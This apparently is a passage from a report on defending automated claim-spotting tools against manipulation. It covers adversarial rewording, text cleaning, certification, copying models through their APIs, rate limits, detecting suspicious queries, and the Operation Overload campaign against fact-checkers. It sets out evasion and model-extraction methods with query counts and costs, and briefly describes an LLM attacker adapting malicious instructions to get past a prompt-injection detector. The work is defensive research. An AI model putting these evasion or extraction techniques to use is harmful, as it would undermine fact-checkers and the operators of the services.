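*RADAR* (2026) uses language models as both attacker and detector. The attacker rewrites news to get it past the detector, which the researchers update after each round. The attacker learns whether it succeeded and also receives examples of attacks that worked and a written critique that identifies the suspicious passages and explains what gave them away. This feedback makes it a stronger opponent for training the detector. The researchers also tested the detector on fake news from a separate attacker not used in training, and describe the results as initial evidence that the improvement carries over.

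That last test matters because a detector can become very good at recognising one generator's patterns. *MANTIS* (2026) takes a related approach for fake-news detectors, changing articles along several dimensions and training on the worst case for each. Neither project deals with check-worthiness, but the method would transfer easily if the developers could afford to have people check the labels.

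### Cleaning the text

Some attacks rely on characters that people overlook, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin "a", or a character with no width. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, cite an experiment in which such characters cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%.

Software can reverse most of these changes with a table of lookalikes and a list of characters to delete. For text in a single alphabet, this barely reduces speed or accuracy. A service that handles several languages needs more care, because it must distinguish a suspicious Cyrillic letter inside an English word from a Russian name written in Cyrillic. Hardly anyone types disguised letters by accident, so they are also a useful warning. A tool could clean the sentence, score it and flag the disguised letters for the fact-checker.

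Misspellings are harder to reverse because the software has to guess the intended word. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that changing a single well-chosen character cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%. Putting a word-recognition model in front of BERT raised accuracy to 75%, recovering roughly two-thirds of the loss.

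A spelling corrector could do more harm to political claims than to film reviews, because it may mistake an unfamiliar surname for a misspelling and turn a claim about a local councillor into nonsense. Leaving numbers and capitalised words unchanged would prevent many of these errors, but an attacker could then misspell those. Either way, the tool should use the corrected text only for scoring and show fact-checkers the original.

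Cleaning the text doesn't help when the manipulated sentence is fluent and uses ordinary words. Simplifying the text, the defence that Bethany and colleagues tried on complete systems, goes further but risks changing the claim.

### Filters that look for manipulation

A filter can detect manipulated texts rather than repair them. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) tested language models in this role. A filter based on Llama caught 90% of manipulated texts but also flagged 24% of unmanipulated ones. One based on Mistral raised no false alarms but caught only 6% of manipulated texts. One based on Gemma caught 99% but also flagged 97% of unmanipulated texts, too many to be useful.

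Even the Llama filter would be unworkable for claim spotting. Full Fact processes a third of a million sentences on a weekday. Suppose 1% of them were manipulated, which is surely too high. The filter would correctly flag about 3,000 sentences and wrongly flag about 80,000 others. Checking those 83,000 sentences would add to the reading that the tool is supposed to reduce for fact-checkers.

A filter with a very low false-alarm rate could still be useful even if it caught only a minority of attacks, as long as its warnings moved a sentence up the list instead of removing it. Disguising a claim would then no longer help a speaker whose attack was detected, and a false alarm would only bring an honest speaker a little extra attention.

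### Averaging over rewordings and models

An attacker usually finds one wording of a claim that fools the model, but the model may still classify other wordings correctly. Chai and colleagues built a defence on that idea. A language model paraphrases each incoming text several times, the detector scores the paraphrases and the original, and the system averages the scores.

Suppose the biscuit company has found a wording that scores 0.2, but five rewordings of it score 0.9 on average. The overall score is (0.2 + 5 × 0.9) ÷ 6, or 0.78, which is above a cutoff of 0.5, so the attack fails. It might still work if fact-checkers read only the top of a ranked list, because an unaltered claim that scores 0.9 in every version would rank higher. Taking the median instead of the average would solve this, since one very low score among six hardly affects the median.

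Chai and colleagues proved that the probability of a correct answer has a lower limit, which rises with the number of rewordings. How much each extra rewording helps in practice depends on how different the rewordings are. If five rewordings each had an independent 80% chance of being right, a majority of them would be right 94% of the time. If they all succeeded or failed together, five would be no better than one. Rewordings from a single language model probably fall in between.

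Their full detector also uses an ensemble of several models with different strengths. It gives less weight to models whose answers vary widely across rewordings of the same text, and to rewordings on which the models disagree. The team trained the models and the weighting system in turn on attack examples, using separate data for each because models look more reliable than they are on texts they were trained on.

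Chai and colleagues tested the detector on hate speech, rumours and extremist content, and report that it was more accurate under attack and held up well against different kinds of attack. Jin and colleagues found that altered reviews which fooled one model often failed to fool another with a different design, which also fits the case for ensembles. ClaimBuster could combine its existing models from three generations, although the oldest is much less accurate and would need a low weight.

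The added burden is mostly computing. Three models would each score the original sentence and five rewordings, giving 18 scores instead of one. At Full Fact's volume, that would be about 6 million scores a day, and a language model would also have to write about 1.7 million rewordings a day. A newsroom could limit this to the speakers it follows most closely.

Chai and colleagues' defence also assumes that the detector was right about the original text and does well on most rewordings, which is less certain in claim spotting. Whether a sentence is check-worthy can depend on details such as a number or a date, and a language model asked to rephrase freely might round "916,000" to "nearly a million". The average would then partly reflect a vaguer claim than the one in the original text.

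### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

The defences so far have worked against particular attacks in particular tests. Randomised smoothing can prove that no attack of a specified kind will change the answer. The system classifies many randomly altered copies of a sentence and chooses the most common answer. One version hides most of the words in every copy.

The proof is simple. Suppose that each copy shows *k* of the sentence's *n* words, chosen at random, and that an attacker replaces *d* words. A copy that hides all the replaced words is identical before and after the attack, so its vote can't change. The share of copies that show at least one replaced word is

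Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*. If a share *p* of the copies voted "check-worthy" before the attack, at least *p* − Δ still will. The answer is safe whenever that is more than half.

For a sentence of 20 words, the largest possible loss of votes is:

| Words replaced | Each copy shows 5 words | Each copy shows 2 words |
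|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 45% | 19% |
| 3 | 60% | 28% |

If the model labels 90% of the five-word copies "check-worthy", it will still give at least 65% that label after one word is replaced, so the majority label is guaranteed not to change. After two replacements, the share could be as low as 45%, so the guarantee fails. TextFooler changed about three words in twenty on short reviews, and five-word copies can't give a guarantee against that many changes even if the model labels every copy correctly.

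Two-word copies could do this if at least 79% of them voted correctly, but hardly any model could recognise a claim from just "biscuits" and "year". The method works worst on short sentences, which are most of what claim spotters process, because they can lose far fewer clues than a 700-word article can.

The guarantee also covers only replacements of single words. Rewriting a whole sentence replaces nearly all its words, so the proof doesn't cover the language-model rewordings that did well in recent tests. The guarantee is even less useful for a ranked list, since a claim that keeps 65% of its votes is still "check-worthy" but may have dropped from the top of the list to the middle. Estimating *p* reliably also takes hundreds or thousands of votes per sentence.

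*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses a different certification technique, which calculates the worst outcome over every permitted combination of synonyms and trains the model to improve it. On film reviews under attack, the resulting models were 75% accurate, compared with 8% for ordinary models and 35% for models trained on altered examples. These models were smaller and older kinds of network than BERT, because the calculation becomes much looser as networks get deeper.

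For a claim spotter, the hard part would be compiling the list of permitted synonyms. The guarantee is useful only if every swap on the list preserves the claim's meaning. For example, "sold" and "shipped" may be interchangeable in a review but not in a claim about sales figures.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Researchers often test a defence only on texts that fooled the undefended model, as Bethany and colleagues did with text simplification. This test is easy to pass because each text depended on some quirk of that model, and almost any change will make some of them fail.

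*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a more demanding test, this time of a prompt-injection detector. The researchers trained the detector with shifts like ClaimBuster's, among other methods, and tested it on fixed attacks and on attacks that adapted to it. In the adaptive test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds and received feedback after each one on whether the attempt had got past both the model and the defence. To separate real differences from luck, the team trained the basic detector four times, and each adversarially trained version three times, from different random starting points.

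In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion built an attack program that also learns from the changes that worked on earlier texts and adapts to the weaknesses of a particular model. It produced better altered texts with fewer queries than other methods, and it was especially effective against modern language models. The program is closer to an organised campaign, which might put out claims every day for months, than one that starts from nothing with each sentence. Regularly retraining the targeted model should help, because some of what the attacker has learned will go out of date.

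An attacker who knows about a cleaning step would avoid disguised letters and use whole-word changes that the cleaner leaves alone. One who knows about averaging would look for a wording whose rephrasings also score low, which is much harder to find without making the claim vaguer. A good test should therefore measure both how many attacks succeed and how much meaning the successful ones lose. A defence that forces the biscuit company to drop its boast about outselling every rival is useful even if the company's new sentence scores low.

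People should make that judgement where possible. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper cited in the survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), found that language models acting as judges don't measure robustness reliably. Fact-checkers could read a few hundred pairs of sentences in a day or two.

Averaging results across different attacks can also hide a detector's weakness. Chai and colleagues point out that a hardened detector may be 90% accurate against one kind of attack and 10% accurate against another. The average is 50%, but an attacker who tries both will use the second, against which the detector is nearly always wrong. For a claim spotter, the most informative figure would be the share of important claims that still rank high enough for fact-checkers to read that day, under the most successful attack the testers can find.

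## Experiments on access: copying a model and limiting queries

Limits on access protect a claim spotter only if the attacker needs to use the real service. Anyone can build a private copy of ClaimBuster from its public code and data. An attacker can copy a closed service through model extraction, which means training a new model on the API's answers.

### A contest won with ClaimBuster's scores

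In 2019 a team from the University of Copenhagen did something very similar, openly and for a good purpose, in the CheckThat! contest, where teams ranked sentences from political debates and speeches by how much they deserved a fact-check. *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat! Lab* (Elsayed, Nakov and colleagues, 2021) reports that Copenhagen came first of eleven teams.

The contest supplied 16,421 sentences for training, but only 433 of them were check-worthy. In *Neural Weakly Supervised Fact Check-Worthiness Detection with Contrastive Sampling-Based Ranking Loss*, Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2019) made up for the shortage by collecting 271 speeches and debates by Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump and scoring the sentences with ClaimBuster. They trained their model first on those scores, then on the contest's labels. The official measure was mean average precision, which reaches 1 when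 every check-worthy sentence ranks above all the others. The model got 0.166 with ClaimBuster's scores and 0.131 without them, and the lower result would have put the team third.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Neural Check-Worthiness Ranking with Weak Supervision* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2019), came closer to copying ClaimBuster itself. The team sent 37,732 sentences through the public API, which they treated as a black box because its training data wasn't public at the time. They also built their own version of ClaimBuster from its published description. That version did worse than the live service at first, but about as well once they added the API's scores to its training data. A separate model of their own design, also trained on the API's scores, did better than the live service.

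### What a copy is good for

A rival firm wants a copy that is accurate on ordinary text, while someone trying to evade the service needs one that makes the same mistakes. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) calls these aims accuracy extraction and fidelity extraction. The Copenhagen model would have suited a rival better, because the team finished training it on fact-checkers' choices rather than on ClaimBuster's errors.

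A faithful copy gives the evader white-box access to a model very close to the target. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that an attacker can study a copy offline, where the original's access controls and usage limits don't apply. The operator sees only the queries made to build the copy, perhaps months before anyone uses it.

### Solving for a model's weights

Simple models that return exact scores are the easiest to copy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, which both host machine-learning models. One Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The slowest attack, on a BigML decision tree, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes.

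The Amazon models used logistic regression, which calculates a score *p* from a weighted total *m* in the same way as the two-number model in the section on adversarial training. An attacker can work backwards from the score to the total:

*m* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

Every score therefore gives one equation. A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one constant, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all.

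The two-number model had weights of 3 and 4. Suppose that its constant is −1 and that an attacker can choose the two numbers directly:

| Numbers sent | Score returned | *m* | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.269 | −1 | The constant is −1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.881 | 2 | The first weight is 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.953 | 3 | The second weight is 3 + 1 = 4 |

This wouldn't work on ClaimBuster's newer model, which has about 110 million weights and combines them in a more complex way, so attackers have to train a copy instead.

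### Copying a BERT service

Training a copy is also cheap. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied a BERT model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 93.1% accuracy. They used none of its training data and sent it 67,349 queries, which would have cost about $62 at Google's prices.

| Text sent | Answers returned | Copy's accuracy | Agreement with the original |
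|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Probabilities | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Wikipedia text | Probabilities | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Wikipedia text | Labels only | 91.3% | 94.2% |

With a tenth of the Wikipedia queries, costing about $6, the copy was still 89.6% accurate. It helps the attacker to start from BERT, which is free to download. On a question-answering task, a copy that didn't start from BERT did far worse.

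Some tasks were harder to copy. A model that answered yes-or-no questions about a passage was 76.1% accurate, but its copy reached only 72.7% after 471,350 queries costing about $516. Claim spotting is more like sorting reviews, because the model reads one sentence and chooses between two classes. A claim spotter is therefore probably among the easier models to copy.

### Attacks that carry over from the copy

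In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) copied four BERT classifiers, used the copies to choose which words to misspell, and then sent the misspelled texts to the originals. The last two columns show how often the originals misclassified those texts, depending on whether the attacker built the copy from probabilities or from labels only.

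| Classifier | Queries | Cost | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy | Attacks that worked (probabilities) | Attacks that worked (labels only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | $22 | 85.5% | 85.3% | 48.6% | 40.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | $520 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| News topics | 112,000 | $112 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Blog topics | 7,098 | $7 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

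These rates are much higher than the ones Jin and colleagues found when they tried altered reviews on models of a different design. The cheapest copy was also the least accurate on ordinary text, yet its attacks worked most often, so an operator can't assume that a mediocre copy is harmless. However, the attacks used typos, which a spelling corrector could partly undo, and a press release full of them would embarrass the company that published it.

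An attacker can also combine a copy of the model with a limited number of live queries. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes one such attack on a commercial text API, in which the copy was used to find synonym swaps that might change the API's answer. The answer stayed the same for 120 calls and then changed, within the budget of 600 calls. This single example shows that the method can work, but not how often it does.

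*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of copying a commercial language model, which is relevant to newsrooms that use one. With 1,000 queries each, the method whose copy sounded most like the original didn't produce the most accurate copy. Using 10,000 queries instead made some copies worse. A copied model would help someone evade detection only if it also picked out the same claims as the original, which the study didn't test.

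### Keys and daily limits

A registered key links queries to an account, so the operator can count them and cut off anyone who misuses the service. *Deep Learning Model Security* (2024) recommends limiting how many queries each user or IP address can send in a given period. The time an attack then takes is

days = queries needed ÷ (number of accounts × daily limit per account).

With a limit of 100 queries a day:

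| Task | Queries | One account | Twenty accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion that needs 1,000 queries per text | 1,000 | 10 days | Half a day |
| Evasion that needs ten queries per text | 10 | 10 texts a day | 200 texts a day |
| The $6 copy of the film-review model | 6,735 | 67 days | 3 to 4 days |
| The first Copenhagen experiment | 37,732 | Over a year | 19 days |
| Scoring one political debate | about 1,500 | 15 days | Under a day |

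A ten-day wait would stop a politician who has to answer a question the next day, but not a company planning a product launch months ahead. The query limit hinders the ten-query method that Bethany and colleagues used on complete systems only if an attacker wants to disguise a great many claims.

Newsrooms would suffer most, as the last row shows. The three debates in the 2019 contest's test data averaged about 1,500 sentences each, so a newsroom with one key couldn't process a debate of that length in two weeks. The operator could give higher limits to newsrooms it has verified. Or it could count only reworded versions of the same sentence towards the limit, since an evader sends many of these, while a debate transcript contains many different sentences.

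Opening several accounts defeats any limit that applies to each account separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that organised attempts to copy its Claude models involved more than 16 million interactions from about 24,000 accounts. That is an average of about 670 per account, so even a limit of 100 a day per account would have allowed all of them within a week. A free claim spotter is worth much less, and few people would open thousands of accounts to copy one, but opening twenty takes much less effort, particularly if registering requires only an e-mail address.

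### Rounded scores and bare labels

An API can return less detail. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on their equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks that used only labels. In the two-number example, an attacker can still recover weights of 2.99 and 3.94 from scores rounded to two decimal places. If the service rounds to one decimal place, the third score becomes 1.0 and the formula has no finite answer, so the attacker has to try other inputs.

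Returning only labels, without scores, greatly increased the number of queries needed to copy simple models, sometimes by a factor of 100. It made almost no difference to the film-review copy. In the four-classifier study, it reduced the share of attacks that worked by 8 to 15 percentage points. Withholding scores therefore does more to hinder evasion than to prevent copying, at least for models built on BERT. It also slows down anyone who queries the live service to find a wording that evades detection.

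Even mild rounding makes the scores less useful to honest users. ClaimBuster's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so rounding to two decimal places would turn both 0.998 and 0.9999 into 1.00 and leave a newsroom with ties at the top of its list. Returning only a ranking avoids ties but helps attackers, because someone who submits ten wordings together can see which one ranks last. Broad bands such as "high", "medium" and "low" would reveal less to an attacker, and a fact-checker could still read everything in the top band.

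### Adding noise to the answers

The operator can also change each score by a small random amount. Wang and colleagues add noise before the model converts its internal totals into probabilities. If two sentences have totals that differ by Δ and the noise on each has a standard deviation of σ, the chance that they stay in the right order is

Φ(Δ ÷ (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

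Suppose a claim scores 0.998 and a reworded version scores 0.985. Their totals are about 6.2 and 4.2, so Δ is 2. Noise with a σ of 1 would put them in the wrong order about 8% of the time. If the attacker sends each version four times and averages the totals, σ falls by half and the error rate drops to about 0.2%. In general, averaging *M* answers divides σ by √*M*. An attacker can therefore overcome this kind of noise by sending several times as many queries.

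The team tested how much averaging repeated answers helps an attacker copy an image classifier. A copy made without any defence was 60.5% accurate. Noise reduced this to 50.0%, but accuracy rose to 56.9% when the attacker averaged four answers per image and to 60.4% with sixteen. The operator can defeat simple averaging by using the same noise every time an input is repeated. The copy then stayed at 50.3% even after sixteen repeats. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can get fresh noise by paraphrasing the input. Someone trying to evade a claim spotter already paraphrases.

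Noise also hurts the service's legitimate users. In experiments by He and colleagues, heavy noise halved the share of attacks that worked on blog topics, but it cut the service's accuracy from 97.1% to 62.2%. The attacker's copy was 81.8% accurate, so it was more accurate than the service customers paid for. This can happen because training on many noisy answers averages out some of the noise, which a customer who gets one answer at a time can't do.

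Wang and colleagues propose adding noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged. In their tests on multiple-choice questions, the strongest setting left two of three copied language models no better than they were before training on the service's answers. But a newsroom flagged by mistake would receive a badly ordered list and might never find out, whereas a clear refusal would at least prompt it to complain.

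### Tracing a stolen copy

Watermarking is one of several defences meant to identify a copy after somebody has made it. The service deliberately gives wrong answers to a few queries and records them. If a suspicious model later gives the same wrong answers, its owner probably trained it on the service's answers. Krishna and colleagues watermarked 0.1% of queries and found that copies memorised the wrong answers. At Full Fact's volume, 0.1% would mean about 330 deliberately wrong scores every weekday.

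Watermarking could help against a rival that sells the copy, because the operator can query the copy, but it doesn't help against an evader who keeps the copy on a laptop. Krishna and colleagues expected that someone who knew about the watermark could remove it, for instance by training the copy again on different queries. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested newer ways of tracing copies of language models and found that the hidden signals often didn't survive training. They also found that a test of whether one model derived from another sometimes failed to rank real copies above unrelated models.

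### Looking for suspicious queries

An operator needs separate detectors for evasion and model copying, because an evader sends many versions of one sentence, while someone copying a model usually sends many different sentences.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting attacks in progress by looking for runs of similar queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain that these detectors store recent queries and flag new ones that are too similar. Counting more queries as similar catches more attacks but flags more honest users, and the researchers derived limits on how well any such detector can catch attacks without flagging honest users. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that attackers who adapted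 to the detector beat four of these systems, and that several modified versions didn't solve the problem.

That research dealt mainly with images. Political text contains many innocent near-duplicates, because candidates reuse the same lines at every rally and broadcasters correct their captions. A detector for claim spotting could ignore exact repeats and flag only long series of small changes. It would still miss an attack that needs only ten queries, and it would have to compare queries across accounts to catch an attacker who uses several.

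To detect copying, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a whole batch of new queries with past traffic from honest users. Software turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a formula measures how far apart the two groups are:

distance² = average similarity among new queries + average similarity among old queries − 2 × average similarity between new and old.

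If the new queries resemble the old ones, the three averages are nearly equal and the result is close to zero. The operator sets the alarm level by comparing batches of legitimate traffic with each other, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector flagged every batch that came entirely from an attacker and only 0.3% of honest ones. It caught 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the queries were the attacker's, but only 59.0% when the share was a twentieth. In a separate test with batches of 100, it caught only 4.8% of those in which a tenth of the queries came from an attacker. An account limited to 100 queries a day would take 15 days to fill a batch of 1,500, so a strict daily limit also delays detection unless the operator pools queries from several accounts.

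Older detectors did badly on text. PRADA, designed for image classifiers, flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance. The new method can also fail if an attacker's queries get into the record of honest traffic. When they made up 5% of that record, it flagged 62.7% of honest batches.

It also depends on the attacker's queries being unusual. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested this detector and two others, questions generated from templates stood out, but those drawn from a fixed collection of ordinary prompts were largely indistinguishable from honest traffic. Somebody who copied a claim spotter by querying it with real political speeches, as the Copenhagen team did, would look like a busy newsroom. The queries would be the same whether the person wanted to win a contest or evade fact-checkers.

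### Delayed and batched answers

A delay matters most when each query depends on the previous answer. One stage of Tramèr and colleagues' attack on Amazon worked this way, so they couldn't send its queries in batches. An attack with 1,000 such steps would take almost six weeks if the service returned its answers once an hour.

Most attackers can reduce the number of steps. The press officer in the earlier example could use one batch to test the effect of removing each of the 20 words, then one batch for each of the four words to be replaced. The five batches would take five hours. Copying a model may need only one batch, because the attacker can choose all the sentences in advance.

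Hourly scores would suit a newsroom that reads a daily list of claims, but would be useless during a live debate. The operator could give verified newsrooms immediate scores and everyone else slower ones, or it could score live debates itself and publish the results, as ClaimBuster did in 2016. With the second option, only the candidates could choose which sentences were scored.

### What security guidance asks for

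General security guidance recommends many of the same measures. NIST's 2025 catalogue mentions limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones as defences against model extraction, but warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes model copying under "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for language-model applications. OWASP recommends rate limits, access controls and monitoring, and advises services not to reveal more about their probabilities than users need.

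ETSI, a European standards organisation, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025. Under these requirements, developers who offer an API to outsiders must protect it against attacks, for example by limiting the rate of access. Operators must also log system and user actions to help them investigate incidents.

A small university team could meet most of these requirements with a free API key, a daily limit and an ordinary server log. OWASP's advice about probabilities is harder to apply because newsrooms use a claim spotter for its scores.

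### Keeping journalists' queries private

Both kinds of detector need a record of past queries, and a detector that compares accounts needs the records for all accounts in one place. An official under investigation would especially want to see that combined record.

The operator could store fingerprints, short codes calculated from each query, instead of the text. Blacklight, one of the four detectors that adaptive attackers beat, uses fingerprints. Fingerprints offer less privacy than they seem to, because an official who got hold of the log could calculate the fingerprints of their own past statements and look for matches. The lists of numbers that the extraction detector uses have the same weakness.

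Mixing a secret key into each fingerprint would prevent this, unless the intruder also got the key. If the operator replaced the key every day and destroyed the old one, even its own staff couldn't interpret the previous day's fingerprints. The detector could then recognise a series of similar queries within one day, but not an attack spread over a month. Daily replacement is therefore worthwhile if the newsrooms using the service have more to fear from a leak than from slow evasion.

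The safest course for a sensitive investigation is to run the model on the newsroom's own computer, where nobody outside can log the queries. Newsrooms can do this with ClaimBuster's code.

### Should a claim spotter be open?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model that detects spam or fraud must stay confidential to be useful, because anyone who learns how it works can often avoid it. A claim spotter also faces people who want it to miss their claims. Keeping its code, data and exact scores private would force these people to spend time and money, and some would give up.

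Openness has already produced useful results. The Copenhagen team built a better claim spotter because ClaimBuster's scores were free. Hansen and colleagues also plotted the scores of Clinton's and Trump's sentences and found that Clinton's were slightly higher overall. This doesn't prove that the model was biased, since Clinton may have made more statements that fact-checkers could test. But a party that suspects a fact-checking tool of favouring its opponents is unlikely to trust the developers' assurances, and open scores let someone independent check.

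The argument depends partly on who the attackers are. Modest obstacles would stop many of them if most are casual, such as a press officer with a few hours to spare. But if they are mostly organisations that can open twenty accounts or pay for a copy of the model, the same obstacles would mainly keep out researchers and small newsrooms.

A compromise would be to keep only the newest model and its training sentences private. Newsrooms could still run the older model for confidential work, and researchers could still examine it. But attacks developed on the old model might also work on the new one. In the news-topic test by He and colleagues, 37.2% of attacks still worked when the copy was a larger version of BERT than the original, compared with 47.5% when the two were the same size. Before each release, the developers could test how many of the attacks that fool the old model also fool its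 replacement.

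## Field reports: campaigns aimed at fact-checkers and their tools

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a case of someone probing a claim-spotting or fact-checking API to get a real claim past fact-checkers. The people known to have fooled these services were researchers testing them, including Bethany and colleagues, who fooled ClaimBuster and Perplexity. Liu and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had paid relatively little attention to how well automated fact-checking withstands attack.

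### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

The lack of reported attacks is more reassuring if an attack would be likely to become public. Suppose you thought there was a 30% chance that somebody had seriously tried to game a claim spotter. The lack of reports should lower your estimate to about 8% if four in five such attempts would have been reported by now, but only to about 28% if one in ten would have been.

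The true figure is probably closer to one in ten. Operators rarely publish their query logs, and the logs wouldn't show a sender's motive or whether attackers had practiced on a private copy of the tool. Successful evasion also leaves little trace, because the claim looks like any other that went unchecked.

Other kinds of abuse are much easier to see. A flood has to reach fact-checkers to work, so they know about it. Altered copies of a debunked post are public, and anyone with a good search tool can compare them with the original. The documented cases are therefore weak evidence of which abuses are most common.

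### Operation Overload

The best-documented campaign against fact-checkers is a pro-Russian one that began by August 2023 and is known as Matryoshka, Storm-1679 or Operation Overload. The last name comes from *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024), an investigation by the Finnish organisation CheckFirst and its partner Reset Tech. The investigators obtained 221 emails from 20 of the targeted organisations, collected more than 250 fake videos and images, and mapped 100 fake accounts on X. They found that the campaign had targeted more than 800 organisations on X.

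Each false story followed roughly the same route. The operators posted it on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on pro-Kremlin websites. They then used X accounts to reply to newsrooms and fact-checkers, asking them to verify it, and later sent emails with links to the earlier posts. A single story might come with a video carrying a stolen BBC or Euronews logo, a photograph of graffiti and a screenshot of an article, so that it seemed to have spread by itself.

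The senders used Gmail accounts and posed as concerned citizens, but they wrote only from Monday to Friday and took Western bank holidays off. In February 2024, a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of them with an assessment of the stories. The sender said they respected CORRECTIV's judgement and asked whether as many people as possible could see its work. The investigators concluded that the operators wanted their fakes debunked in public, because a debunk also spreads the story. One reply is limited evidence of a whole campaign's aims, but the constant requests for verification also support this conclusion.

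It is less clear who runs the campaign. In *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, an analysis for the German research centre CeMAS, Meyer (2026) describes earlier reports that link it to two Russian companies working for the presidential administration. The evidence is circumstantial and includes shared tactics and distribution networks, and a Telegram channel that also appears in a leaked presentation.

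### How much work it caused

The CheckFirst and Reset Tech team found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news organisations covering about 50 of the fakes, or five per fake. They estimated that the total for all the fakes would be at least two to three times higher. The emails themselves were a small burden. The 221 emails to 20 organisations average about 11 each over roughly nine months, although the organisations may not have kept every one. Much of the work came from many organisations writing about the same story, and a few stories attracted dozens of articles. Some of this repetition was useful, since a debunk in Polish doesn't help many German readers, but much of it probably wasn't.

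Fact-checkers responded by warning one another. SEE Check interviewed three of them in south-eastern Europe for *Operation Overload in SEE*. At Faktograf in Croatia, staff took the first few emails for genuine enquiries. Raskrinkavanje in Montenegro lost time to them, but its newsroom kept working normally. At Raskrikavanje in Serbia, Vesna Radojević noticed that the emails all had the same structure and used the same sensational words. All three organisations learned to recognise the messages, and SEE Check reports that the campaign's effect on fact-checkers in the region has greatly diminished. That conclusion is based on impressions, not measurements of time lost, but it is plausible because recognising a familiar email takes seconds.

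The operators continued their campaign, and CheckFirst's third *Operation Overload* report counted more than 700 emails and nearly 600 new fakes since September 2024, many of them made or altered with AI.

Social media companies also began to remove more of the material. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), X took down 73% of the posts sampled in the second quarter of 2025, up from 20% in the first. TikTok and Bluesky removed more than 90%. Analysts found no notable engagement from real users with the posts that remained.

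At least one of the campaign's videos did reach millions of people, after accounts unconnected to the campaign reposted it. The video, from early 2025, falsely claimed that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. It was one of 135 items in ISD's analysis of that period. Joseph Bodnar of ISD argued that one success in a hundred would be enough for the operators. If he is right, fact-checkers can't safely ignore everything the campaign produces.

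The campaign was active again before Germany's state and municipal elections in September 2026. Between 30 June and 28 August, Meyer documented 141 different videos that falsely accused 53 politicians of offences including murder and corruption. ISD's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) found 269 posts in 21 days, but also recycled stories, basic production errors and little direct reach.

### What such a flood would do to a ranked list

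Operation Overload is a flooding campaign aimed at people. None of these investigations reports that the operators tested their sentences on a claim spotter or designed them to score well, but the sentences may score well anyway. SEE Check's examples include the claims that the Biden administration spent $18 million on juggling courses for Ukrainian soldiers and that 69% of the members of Germany's newly elected parties were involved in paedophile scandals. Both contain a number, one of the two most informative cues in ClaimBuster's older model. A text-based tool would still often miss such claims because the campaign relies heavily on videos and images, which another program would first have to transcribe.

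If they did reach the tool, a fairly small flood could be enough. For a team with time to read *k* claims, a claim in place *r* drops out of view once

*k* − *r* + 1

new items rank above it. With *k* at ten, seven fakes would hide the fourth-ranked claim.

The 269 German posts average about 13 a day, so they could fill the whole list if the tool showed every post separately and scored them all highly. Meyer's 141 different videos average only two or three a day. The two counts come from different samples and periods, but they suggest that grouping copies of the same item would remove most of these entries.

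Fact-checkers recognised the campaign mainly by how the claims were sent and shared, rather than by their content. The emails came from similar Gmail addresses and linked to the same Telegram channels, and one bot network on X made all its reposts of an item within the same minute. An API that receives only a sentence can't use any of this, so the newsroom would have to filter by source before it sends the text or when it reads the results.

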